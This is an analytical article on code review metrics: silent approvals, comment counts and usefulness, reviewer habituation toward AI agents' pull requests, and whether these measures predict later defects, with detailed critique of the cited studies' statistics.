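The change within repositories better reflects what happened at a typical project. But the levels make the later rise look less dramatic, because nearly half of the 13.8 points only reversed the earlier fall. Over all seven years, the level rose by 7.2 points.

Even if the typical repository became 8.4 points more silent after 2022, the timing doesn't show that AI was responsible. The placebo test is evidence against a steady drift that began before 2022, but it can't rule out other causes that appeared later. Some projects may have started requiring an approval for every merge, which would turn unreviewed merges into silent approvals, as in the invented team above. Others may have lost experienced reviewers or moved their discussions to chat. Reviewsaur found that the typical pull request grew from 85 to 124 lines between 2022 and 2026, and that the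 busiest reviewers handled 47% more code. AI may well have contributed to both, but projects can also grow busier for other reasons.

AI could also make reviewers comment less without making them less careful. If an automated reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems, a person who reads the change as closely as before may have nothing to add.

A stronger test would check whether approvals without comments rose most in the projects that adopted AI earliest or used it most. It would need adoption dates and amounts of use, because the presence of a configuration file no longer distinguishes projects. Reviewsaur acknowledges this difficulty, and its report includes a section on a finding it withdrew.

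### Changes that need little review

A silent approval is most worrying when the change needs scrutiny, and many changes don't. In *On The Impact of Merge Request Deviations on Code Review Practices*, Kansab, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025) studied merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, at a networking software company. They labeled samples from five groups of projects with the help of the company's engineers, and called any merge request opened for a purpose other than a full review a "deviation". Deviations made up between 22.59% and 37.02% of the sample, depending on the group.

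The researchers sorted the deviations into seven types: drafts and experiments, library updates, changes to build settings, removal of unused code, reversals of earlier changes, huge restructurings and empty merge requests. Library updates were the most common type in four of the five groups. The overall share varied between organizations, from 17.88% in a major project at a second company to 10.69% in Inkscape, an open-source drawing program. Adding documentation updates as an eighth type raised Inkscape's share to 16%.

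The team's rules determine how much these changes distort a silent-approval rate. At the networking company, 94% to 96% of library updates had no comments, no assigned reviewer and no approval, so they would count there as unreviewed merges and not affect the share of silent approvals. On a team that requires an approval for every merge, the same updates would be approved without comment and push the rate up. Suppose 15 of the 30 wordless approvals in the invented example were library updates. Removing them would cut silent cases from 30% of merges to 18%, and from 69% of approvals to 62%.

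Kansab and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time between deviations and ordinary merge requests, so analysts can't use completion time to filter out deviations. A language model that they trained on 15 labelled examples of each type identified deviations with up to 91% accuracy. When they trained a model on one group's projects and tested it on another's, accuracy was only 54% to 72%.

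The labels are also debatable. Kansab and colleagues treat most changes to build and deployment settings as needing little or no review, yet one wrong setting can take a service offline. Library updates can introduce bugs or malicious code. Excluding such changes from a silent-approval rate makes sense if reviewers rarely have anything to write about them, but they can still be unsafe to approve unread.

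Some companies have stopped asking people to approve many routine changes. In *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company Vercel distinguishes agreeing on what to build from checking that the result works. It argues that most changes in a mature codebase need only the checking, which AI can handle well. A team that adopts this policy will probably see its share of silent approvals fall even if its reviewers work exactly as before, because the changes they used to approve without comment no longer need their approval.

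### Cut-offs on dashboards

Some engineering dashboards turn rates like these into grades. Waydev's *Rubber-Stamped PRs %*, a guide to one metric in its analytics product, divides teams into four bands:

| Rubber-stamped pull requests | Waydev's interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | High-quality review process |
| 10–25% | Generally acceptable |
| 25–50% | Many reviews may be superficial |
| Over 50% | Critical, needs immediate correction |

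Waydev counts a pull request as rubber-stamped if its reviews were very quick and superficial. Waydev's guide doesn't give a time limit or explain how the software identifies a superficial review. It also gives no evidence that teams in the lower bands examine code more closely or catch more problems, so the cut-offs are best read as opinion.

If the bands were applied to a simple count of silent approvals, the invented team's grade would depend on how the rate was defined. A rate of 69% of approvals would be critical, 30% of merges would be a concern, and 18% of merges with library updates excluded would be acceptable. To set a meaningful cut-off, a manager would have to pick one definition, take a random sample of the silent approvals it flags, and ask the reviewers soon afterwards what they had checked.

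## The number and content of review comments

Many teams count comments to distinguish a one-word review from one with forty detailed objections, since neither is a silent approval. They may report comments per pull request, comments per reviewer, or comment density, which is the number of comments per 100 or 1,000 changed lines.

LinearB, which sells dashboards to engineering teams, calls its version "Review Depth". Silverstone's guide, *Review Depth Metric*, defines it as the number of comments, suggestions and change requests that a reviewer leaves on a merged pull request. A reviewer who leaves three comments in the first round of review, two in the second and one in the third scores 6. If they leave one comment on another pull request, their average is 3.5. Three silent approvals would lower that to 1.4 if LinearB counts them as zeros, but the guide doesn't say whether it does. Because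 the metric ignores pull requests that never merge, a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw and persuades the author to drop the change gets no credit. The guide claims that more Review Depth means fewer bugs after release, but gives no evidence.

Analysts also have to decide whether to count replies. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) kept only the first comment in each thread, which removed nearly half of the human comments they had collected. Including replies can therefore nearly double the comment count.

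### Adjusting for size

Two comments on a 10-line change give a density of 200 comments per 1,000 lines, while ten careful comments on a 2,000-line change give a density of 5. By this measure the first review looks forty times as deep, though the second probably took far more work. On a 10-line change, a single comment raises the density from 0 to 100, so moderate values are impossible.

Averaging makes this worse because a team could calculate its comment density in two ways. The mean of the two densities is 102.5 comments per 1,000 lines, but dividing all 12 comments by all 2,010 lines gives about 6 per 1,000.

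One remedy is to compare each change only with others of similar size. Suppose a team's changes of under 50 lines average half a comment each, and its changes of over 1,000 lines average eight. The small review then has four times the usual number of comments and the large one 1.25 times, so the gap between them shrinks from fortyfold to about threefold. Wide size bands still group changes of 1,000 lines with changes of 5,000.

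A regression estimates how many comments to expect at each size without using bands, and it can account for other factors. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) fitted one to comments on individual files in popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 12% of their 219,476 pull requests had any review comments from people, so their model estimates separately whether a file gets any comments and how many it gets. Files with more added lines drew more comments, as did pull requests with more commenters, while test files drew fewer. An analyst can use a model like this to check whether a review produced more or fewer comments than similar changes usually do.

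### Why more comments can be a bad sign

Even after adjusting for the size of the change, the number of comments depends on the quality of the code, because a careful reviewer finds more to comment on in a sloppy change. In *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness*, Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) report that reviewers at Samsung's research institute in Bangladesh left no comments on more than a third of changes because they considered the code acceptable as it was. Ranking reviewers by comment count therefore favors those whose colleagues write worse code.

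Most review comments aren't about whether the code works. Bird and Bacchelli found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than people expected. For *Towards Automated Classification of Code Review Feedback to Support Analytics*, Turzo, Faysal and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,828 comments from Nova, an open-source project, by hand. Only 13% concerned functional problems such as faulty logic or missing validation. Another 33% were about how the code was organized, named or laid out, 24% were questions, praise or design discussion, 21% were about documentation, and 9% raised concerns that turned out to be invalid. A pull request can easily have more comments about variable names than about a serious bug.

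### What authors find useful

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Microsoft researchers Bosu, Greiler and Bird tried to count only useful comments. They called a comment useful if the author of the change judged that it helped make the code correct, consistent with team conventions or otherwise better. They interviewed seven developers, who rated 145 comments on their own code. The developers valued comments about bugs most, but many also saw some value in corrections to spelling or indentation, so the researchers counted these as useful. The researchers didn't count praise or questions that reviewers asked only to understand the code.

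The researchers then labeled another 844 comments themselves and trained a decision tree, a program that classifies each comment through a series of yes-or-no tests. The most informative test was whether the author later changed code within one line of the comment. In cross-validation, 89.1% of the comments the tree labeled useful were useful, and it found 85.1% of all the useful comments. It classified 65.5% of about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects as useful.

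The tree was much worse at recognizing useless comments than useful ones. Five developers rated 125 comments on their own code, calling 97 useful and 28 not useful. The tree correctly identified 91 of the 97 but only 14 of the 28 (calculated by subtraction), so a manager using it to find reviewers who write filler would miss half of the useless comments.

The results support some of the doubts about raw counts. In the labeled comments, 88% of single-comment threads were useful, compared with 51% of longer threads, many of which were discussions or disputes. Across the five projects, 32% to 37% of comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had reviewed it before. The share of useful comments also fell as the number of files in a change grew.

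Usefulness to the author is different from review depth. A newcomer who asks why a function locks a database table may have read the code more closely than a colleague who points out a typo, but under the Microsoft definition only the typo comment counts as useful. The definition therefore excludes specific questions, which are good evidence of attention.

### Samsung's scorecard

Samsung's institute used comment counts and usefulness to choose the winner of a Best Reviewer Award every two months. Staff read the comments and ranked reviewers by how many they wrote and what share were useful. To replace this, Hasan and colleagues built a dashboard based on the balanced scorecard, a management method that sets goals and tracks measures of progress toward them. It reports, among other things:

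- *comment usefulness density = useful comments ÷ all comments*
- *issue density = useful comments ÷ reviews*
- *review impact = 10 × reviews + 15 × useful comments − 2 × other comments*

Unlike the old award, the impact score gives reviewers credit for approving sound code without comment, but it gives the same credit for rubber stamps. Four silent approvals earn 40 points, as many as one review with two useful comments.

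To identify useful comments, the researchers collected 2,004 ratings from the developers who had received the comments, then used the ratings to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions matched the developers' ratings 87% of the time. An expert from the company's code quality team, who judged a test sample of the same comments, agreed with the developers only 62% of the time.

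That comparison makes the model look better than it is. The developers had rated about 81% of the comments useful, so a program that called every comment useful would have scored well ahead of the expert and not far behind the model. Finding the useless comments was harder. The model caught about 60% of them and the expert 62.5%, though the expert also wrongly rejected many useful comments. The expert's low score suggests that comments on other people's code are hard to judge.

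The two companies also defined useful comments differently. Samsung's developers dismissed formatting complaints that an automatic checker could have made, while Microsoft's researchers counted nit-picks as useful, so Samsung's 81% is not evidence that its reviewers were better than Microsoft's. Hasan and colleagues rebuilt the Microsoft classifier on Samsung's data, without one feature that Samsung's tool didn't record, and its accuracy was 75%, compared with 83% at Microsoft.

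### Sorting comments by subject

A team that cares mainly about bugs might prefer to count comments by subject. Turzo and colleagues trained a model on their Nova comments to classify comments this way, using the comment text, the surrounding code and measures of what changed afterwards. The model put 59.3% of comments in the correct one of five categories, compared with the 33% that would be correct if every comment were assigned to the largest category.

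The model was least accurate on the categories that mattered most. It recognized only 85 of the 240 comments about functional problems, putting 90 of the rest under code organization, and only 24 of the 158 invalid concerns. Its total for functional comments was much closer, at 204 instead of 240, because the comments it wrongly included mostly offset the ones it missed. These errors may not offset each other for another team or a single reviewer.

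These results come from a small model trained on fewer than 2,000 comments, and a current language model would probably do better. But some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because whether a concern is invalid often depends on facts about the system that are in neither the comment nor the nearby code.

An explanation in a review comment can also be a sign of substance. In *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a large technology company where experts from other divisions inspected code that had already passed review and testing. The experts found more complicated defects than the original reviewers had, and many explained the cause and how to prevent it. Such an explanation is hard to write without understanding the code, but it counts as only one comment.

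### Did the comment change the code?

Checking whether the author acted on a comment avoids some of these judgments. Sun and colleagues did this for 5,652 comments on merged pull requests, 1,166 written by people and the rest by four AI review tools. One language model classified each comment by whether it contained a specific suggestion. Another compared the reviewed version of the file with the merged version to determine whether the author had carried out at least one of the suggestions. On 150 hand-labeled comments, the method was 91.5% accurate at separating comments that authors had acted on from all others.

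Pull request authors acted on 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from each of the four AI tools. Tools that commented on particular blocks of code had higher rates than those that reviewed a whole file. Many of these tools ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the figures are a poor guide to today's AI reviewers.

The method improves on counting comments, but it looks for changes only in the file the reviewer commented on. If a reviewer asks for a test and the author adds it in a new file, the comment counts as ignored. A good warning that the author rejects or postpones also counts as ignored, while a comment that leads the author to fix a typo counts in full. On agent-authored pull requests, steering comments, which instruct the agent without assessing the code, would score well whenever the agent followed them.

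### Fewer comments on later files

A pull request's comment count doesn't show how the comments are spread across its files. GitHub lists the files alphabetically, and Fregnan and colleagues found that files shown later got fewer comments, even after they controlled for added and deleted lines, test files and the number of commenters. A reanalysis of their data in Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) put the drop at about 16% per file, and at that rate the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first.

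The researchers tested whether this reflected a loss of attention. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change with five files of similar length, and hid one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half the participants saw those two files in the opposite order.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
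| Condition that missed a borderline case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the borderline case corresponds to 64% lower odds of finding the bug. The difference for the missing statement was too small to rule out chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them thought a file's position hadn't affected whether they found the bugs.

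This suggests a simple check that needs no language model. If a reviewer's comments on large pull requests nearly always stop after the first few files, the reviewer may also stop reading there. One such pull request is weak evidence, since the later files may be tests or trivial edits.

### Removing comments from bots and AI reviewers

All these measures become unreliable if machine comments are counted as human ones. The most popular tool that Sun and colleagues studied left 19,549 comments on 2,238 pull requests, or almost nine each. Another has a setting that makes it comment even when it finds no problem. A team that installed one of these tools could see its comments per pull request rise sharply without any change in what its human reviewers did.

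An analyst also cannot treat machine comments as a substitute for human ones. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) used ChatGPT to review 179 pull requests on which people had suggested improvements. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points those people had made. It also raised many new ones, about 40% of which were meaningful. Those comments may well have improved the code, but they would not have shown that a person read it.

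The usual filter for bot comments uses account names. Fregnan and colleagues removed every account with "bot" in its name, along with a list of known bots. Sun and colleagues also used the "bot" rule to clean their human comments. The rule would remove a developer named Abbott, and it would miss an AI reviewer that posts through a person's account. Many automated workflows also share the account "github-actions[bot]", so the name isn't enough to tell an AI review from a routine test report. Signature phrases in the text can help identify AI reviews in both cases.

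Text rules can also remove human comments with little content. In *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025) dropped GitHub comments that contained only emojis, a link to a commit or a word such as "Resolved". They also dropped suggestions without an explanation, to avoid misreading them. That made sense for their study, but a depth measure should keep these suggestions, because a reviewer who writes replacement code has clearly engaged with the original line.

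Filters can also discard evidence of reading. Suppose an AI reviewer warns that a value might be missing, and a person replies that an earlier function already guarantees it. If the analyst keeps only the first comment in each thread and then removes AI comments, the whole exchange disappears. It is safer to remove the AI comments first and then keep each human reviewer's first comment in the thread.

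## Changes in a reviewer's behaviour over time

Some people write ten comments on everything they review and others rarely write one, so ranking a team by comments or approvals partly ranks people's habits and the kind of work they get. Comparing each reviewer with their own past removes the differences between reviewers that stay constant. If Ana approves 80% of what she reviews and Ben approves 40%, Ana's colleagues may just write better code. If Ana's rate has risen from 60% to 80% while Ben's has stayed the same, either her reviewing or the code she receives has changed.

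*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) compared 88 reviews by very experienced reviewers with 88 by very inexperienced ones and found that the experienced reviewers gave more suggestions and explanations. Because the comparison is between different people, it can't show whether individual reviewers change over time. People may write fuller comments as they gain experience, or projects may keep asking the people who write full comments to review.

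An analyst can follow several signals through one person's history:

- *approval rate = reviews that approve ÷ all reviews*
- *change-request rate = reviews that request changes ÷ all reviews*
- *comments per review = inline comments ÷ all reviews*
- *approval streak = number of approvals in a row*
- *approvals per day = reviews that approve ÷ days worked*

The first two don't add up to 100%, because GitHub's third verdict, "comment", also counts as a review.

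A streak of approvals means little without the reviewer's usual approval rate. If someone approves 90% of changes and each decision is independent, any ten in a row have a 35% chance of all being approvals. For someone who approves 40%, the chance is about one in 10,000. An alert for ten straight approvals would therefore go off often for the first reviewer and almost never for the second.

Counting a reviewer's approvals per day also helps check their workload. Sixty approvals in six hours allow an average of six minutes each, and if the changes average 400 lines, the reviewer would have to read 4,000 lines an hour. But sixty approvals of routine library updates wouldn't be alarming.

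### A study of 400 repeat reviewers

The main study of this kind is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026), which used AIDev to examine whether people become more lenient as they review more agent-authored pull requests. Of the 2,494 people who reviewed such pull requests in the curated subset, 400 had submitted at least ten reviews. Those 400 wrote 11,429 of the 16,895 human reviews, about two-thirds. Half of them had 17 reviews or fewer, and 52 had at least 50.

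The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and compared the early half with the late half. They also pooled the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, from people's earliest reviews to their latest.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last deciles |
| Change-request rate | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last deciles |
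| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last deciles |
| Words in inline comments per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last deciles |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

Yu and colleagues also report that the change-request rate fell from 11.2% in the early half to 5.6% in the late half. This can't be right, because their decile figures average about 8.9% for the early half and 6.7% for the late half, a much smaller fall.

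The approval rate rose by 6.7 percentage points when averaged across reviews and by 6.1 points when averaged across reviewers. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. A shift this consistent would arise by chance less than once in a million times, according to a paired test.

That test concerns the group, and the figures for any one person are much less reliable. A typical reviewer had only eight or nine reviews in each half, so one extra approval would move their rate by about 12 points. If a reviewer's probability of approving a change stayed at one third, chance alone would produce differences between the halves with a standard deviation of about 23 points, and the observed standard deviation was 25. Yu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers their own approval trends, auditing long streaks and rotating reviewers, but they tested none of these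 ideas. For most of the 400 reviewers, a personal trend line would have shown mostly noise.

Yu and colleagues considered three explanations for the shift. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, been overloaded, or become habituated, meaning that repeated good experiences led them to inspect less. The researchers favor habituation, largely because approvals and comments moved in opposite directions. The correlation between the change in a reviewer's approval rate and the change in their comments per review was −0.556. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate moved by less than 5 points wrote 0.10 more.

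### Why the deciles show a bigger change

The 14.5-point rise between the first and last deciles mostly reflects the same trend as the 6.7-point rise between halves, although it looks like a stronger result. The rise between halves is smaller because each half averages low and high points. The first five deciles average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, a difference of 7.4 points. Comparing only the first and last deciles leaves out the middle, where the change is smaller, and gives more weight to random variation in those two groups.

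How the researchers formed the deciles could also matter. They numbered each person's reviews from first to last, pooled the numbers and sorted them into ten groups. They don't make clear whether they first scaled the numbers to each person's total. If they did, someone with 20 reviews contributes two to every decile, but otherwise the last decile contains only the busiest people, because half of the 400 never reached an eighteenth review.

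Pooling reviews without scaling by person can create a trend even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose Lena reviews ten changes and Omar reviews 90, with constant expected approval rates of 20% and 50% respectively. The first two deciles each contain five of Lena's reviews and five of Omar's, so the expected approval rate is 35%. The other deciles contain only Omar's reviews, so the rate rises to 50%. If the analyst scales by person, every decile contains one of Lena's reviews and nine of Omar's, and the rate stays at 47%.

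*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes real cases of this problem. In one, Facebook users seemed to spend longer on each post as a session went on, but when researchers compared only sessions of the same length, they found that people sped up. The apparent slowdown arose because people with long sessions read more slowly, and only they were left in the later minutes.

A similar pattern appears in performance fixes written by agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that projects accepted 37% of these fixes if they had never seen the agent, and 70% if they had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. Projects may grow to trust an agent, but a project that accepts nearly everything will also reach 20 merges sooner, so permanent differences between projects could produce the same figures.

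Lerman recommends a shuffle test that would work here. An analyst would put each reviewer's verdicts in random order and recompute the deciles. Any trend that remained would have to come from differences in which reviewers were in each decile, because shuffling would have removed any change within a reviewer's history.

In their September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang describe their groups as percentiles of each reviewer's experience, which suggests that they did scale by person. Their new decile table covers only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, yet its first three values exactly match those in the June table, which supposedly covers all 400. The June table probably left out the other 227 too.

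The comparison between halves doesn't have this problem, because Lena and Omar would each contribute a change of zero, apart from chance. The 6-point average rise is therefore the safer figure, and its cause needs explaining.

### More approvals with fewer comments

About 61% of the reviews in the first decile and 52% in the last had the verdict "comment", so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70% of pull requests. Nearly 9 points of the 14.5-point rise in approvals came from a fall in comment-only reviews, and less than 6 from a fall in change requests.

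This makes the approval rate depend on how reviewers divide their comments among reviews. A reviewer who submits two comment reviews and then approves has an approval rate of 33%. If they start putting all their comments into one review before approving, the rate rises to 50%, even though they write the same comments and approve the same pull requests.

Review entries can accumulate quickly. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large project whose record includes 1,089 "comment" reviews without summary text, across 1,904 closed pull requests. A single mathematical problem typically produced several entries, such as an inline comment, a reply, a review and an approval.

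With comment-only reviews excluded, the share of reviews that approved still rose from 71% in the first decile to 88% in the last. However, a reviewer can raise this share by choosing "comment" where they used to choose "request changes". Counting how many pull requests each person eventually approved would be better.

GitHub lets developers comment on pull requests from their own Copilot tasks but not approve them, which can also affect the approval rate. If that rule already applied in mid-2025, the approval rate of a developer who moved from reviewing their own Copilot tasks to reviewing a colleague's would have risen from zero without the developer becoming more lenient. The rule may also partly explain why 52 of the 400 reviewers in the study never approved anything.

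The fall in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks. Reviewers have to explain a request for changes but can approve without writing anything, so when the share of approvals rises, comments per review will usually fall even if they read just as carefully.

By a rough calculation, the higher approval rate could explain most of the fall in inline comments per review. Suppose approvals never had inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout. The overall average would be 1.01 in the first decile, as observed, and the higher approval rate alone would lower it to 0.81 by the last decile, close to the observed 0.79. If approvals instead averaged 0.3 inline comments, the higher approval rate would still explain about two-thirds of the fall.

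The correlation of −0.556 has the same weakness. Under the first set of assumptions, a person whose approval rate rose by 30 points would write 0.42 fewer comments per review even if they handled approvals and change requests as before. Reviewers whose approval rates barely moved wrote slightly more comments than before, which fits this explanation better than a general loss of interest. A fairer test would compare comments on early and late approvals, and separately on early and late change requests.

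Inline comments didn't get much shorter either. Dividing words by comments gives about 18 words per inline comment in the first decile and 17 in the last. The 28% fall in words per review that Yu and colleagues report comes mostly from reviewers leaving fewer comments.

The rise in latency doesn't show whether reviewers spent more or less time inspecting pull requests. Yu and colleagues think reviewers spent less time on inspection while pull requests waited longer, but they had no record of active review time. Latency also includes the time the author spends on revisions, so a reviewer who approves on the third round will look slower than one who approves on the first, and may have read far more.

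### Did the agents get better?

If agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure code quality directly.

Other AIDev results count against a simple version of the explanation that better code caused the shift in approvals. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 closed pull requests that had drawn a review or comment. The share that was merged rose only for Devin, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even though more of its later work was new features, which reviewers tend to accept less often. The rates for Codex and Copilot stayed about the same. If better code had caused the shift, it should have been largest among Devin's reviewers.

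It was largest among Copilot's:

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Change in approval rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

This isn't decisive, because the share of pull requests merged depends on reviewers' strictness as well as code quality. The approval rate per review also measures something different from the merge rate. Pinna and colleagues counted 4.94 reviews per Copilot pull request and 1.39 per Codex pull request, so one approval is a much smaller share of the reviews on a typical Copilot pull request. Only Copilot's shift is clearly distinguishable from zero, although Yu and colleagues describe Devin's as clear too.

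They also looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent's work. In this group, approval rates rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. These similar increases suggest that something about the reviewers changed, and not just one agent's code. The evidence is thin, because there were only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent, and approval rates fell by 10.3 points in the ten involving Cursor.

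A reviewer's behaviour can change without the reviewer becoming less careful. Developers who use an agent for months learn which tasks it handles well and how to describe them. If they also review the results, they will see better pull requests even if the agent stays the same. Yu and colleagues found that the median change size stayed flat, but size is a poor measure of difficulty. In Pinna and colleagues' data, people accepted 82% of documentation changes and 66% of new features, so a shift toward documentation could raise the approval rate without making changes smaller.

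Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a model for each of 343 reviewers, with the number of earlier reviews and the date as predictors. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date, and they concluded that experience explained the shift. But these coefficients aren't directly comparable if one is per review and the other per day. A coefficient of −0.007 a day would halve the odds of approval over 100 days. Each reviewer's experience also rises with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects well.

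### The comparison with human pull requests

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards all pull requests, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human pull requests from the same repositories. The approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

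The July figure for human work comes from only 207 reviews, but dropping it would still leave a fall of nearly 9 points by June. The larger problem is that the control doesn't use the within-reviewer design. Of the 1,851 people who reviewed human pull requests, 728 also reviewed agents' work, and only 26 had enough reviews of agents' work in both periods for a comparison with their own past. Stricter people may have reviewed more of the human pull requests in June than in January.

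The mix of agents also changed. Codex and Copilot don't appear in Pinna and colleagues' data until mid-May 2025, so the January figure for agents mostly reflects reviews of Devin's pull requests, while the July figure covers several products. This change could explain some of the 11-point rise.

The June paper described a decline in human approvals, but in the September follow-up, Yu and colleagues say that these approvals showed no clear direction. Either result for this control is some evidence against a general rise in leniency, but it can't show that people lowered their standards for agents, since better agents or better-chosen tasks would produce the same contrast.

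Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent pull requests merged without human review fell sharply by early 2026, which they see as conflicting with the June study. But they measured coverage in a later period, and people could be reviewing more pull requests while giving each one less attention.

### Looking for drift in the language of comments

If people were losing interest, their comments might become vaguer before their approval rates changed. Yu and colleagues tested this idea in the follow-up, using 10,104 inline comments by 391 of the same reviewers. They measured four things:

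| Measure | What it captures | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How long a text continues before its vocabulary becomes repetitive | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Shannon entropy | How varied the words in a comment are, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | File names, code and line references, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructive specificity | Share of comments with a question, code or an instruction such as "rename" | 73.3% | 70.7% |

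The Shannon entropy of a comment is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct word's share of the comment. A one-word comment has an entropy of zero. "Please rename this variable" has four different words, each with a share of one-quarter, so its entropy is 2 bits.

None of the four measures showed a reliable trend. Among 339 people compared with their own earlier comments, about as many rose as fell on each measure. Comments of at least 15 words showed no decline either.

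This is evidence that reviewers' comments did not get worse, but we can learn little from it about reviews without comments. A reviewer who approves nine changes unread and writes one careful comment on the tenth would score well on all four measures. The comments were also very short, with a median of 11 words, so there was little text to measure.

The researchers then used a language model to turn each comment into a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for comments with similar meanings. For each person, they averaged the embeddings of early and late comments separately and measured the distance between the two averages. The mean distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each person's comments before splitting them, so comments changed more over time than chance would produce.

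Reviewers didn't change in a common direction, and the changes may have nothing to do with how carefully they review. A developer who reviews payment code in spring and search code in summer will write about different things. Comments on the same pull request also tend to resemble each other. Splitting by date keeps most of them together, while shuffling individual comments spreads them across both halves and makes those halves look more alike. Shuffling whole pull requests would have been a better test.

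Yu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to classify groups of five consecutive comments as coming from the early or late part of a person's history. It reached an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines precision, the share of "late" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of late groups that the network finds. The network did only slightly better than a program that always answers "late", which would score 0.71 because 55% of the groups were late.

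Out of 100 groups, 55 would be late and 45 early. The network would correctly label about 49 of the late ones, but it would also mislabel 28 of the early ones as late. Its overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 55% for always guessing "late".

Part of what the network learned may be trivial, because two of its three inputs measured similarity to the person's first five comments, and the early groups of comments include some of those five. If the groups advance one comment at a time, as their number suggests, up to a third of the early groups overlap with the first group, and the network recognized only about 38% of the early groups in total.

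Even a perfect version of this method would detect only where comments fall in a reviewer's history, because the labels "early" and "late" come from the order of the comments. Nobody judged whether the late reviews were worse. A newcomer's comments would also change as they learned to spot subtle bugs, so a monitor built on this method could flag a reviewer who had improved.

The follow-up also found little evidence that the language of review comments could provide an early warning. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in technical specificity, but evidence for the reverse was weak, so a manager would probably see the approval rate change before the comments did.

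## Whether the measures track defects

Fewer comments and faster approvals matter mainly if more defects get through as a result. To validate a proxy for review depth, a study would compare changes of similar size and difficulty by similar authors, and check whether those with apparently shallow reviews later caused more defects. The platform records size and author, but nobody records difficulty, which causes many of the problems in this research.

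The study also has to count the defects that reviewers missed, whereas SmartBear's figures from Cisco count the ones they found.

### Coverage and discussion in Qt, VTK and ITK

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, compared source code directories in four releases from three open-source projects: Qt (an application framework), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). For each directory, they measured how much review its changes had received before the release, then counted the defects that developers fixed there in the next six months. They also considered the directory's size, complexity, earlier defects, amount of recent change and number of authors, and kept the factors that improved each regression.

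After adjusting for other factors, directories with higher review coverage had fewer defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but coverage had no significant association with defects in Qt 5.1 or ITK. In an unadjusted comparison of the two Qt releases, the difference was statistically significant only in Qt 5.1, where 11% of fully reviewed directories had a later defect, compared with 35% of the rest. In Qt 5.0, the figures were 18% and 23%.

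To study depth separately from coverage, the researchers then looked only at directories where every change had been reviewed. Just eight VTK directories qualified, so they excluded VTK.

| Share of a directory's changes | Qt 5.0 | Qt 5.1 | ITK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments from other team members | More defects | More defects | More defects |
| Approved at more than 200 lines an hour | No clear link | More defects | No clear link |
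| Approved only by the author | More defects | No clear link | No clear link |

The first measure is close to a silent-approval rate for whole pull requests, and it is the only one of the three linked to defects in every release. The second uses the time from upload to approval. McIntosh and colleagues say the reviews it flags were certainly rushed, but it can also flag a careful review of a change that mostly moves existing code. Lowering the limit to 100 lines an hour made little difference.

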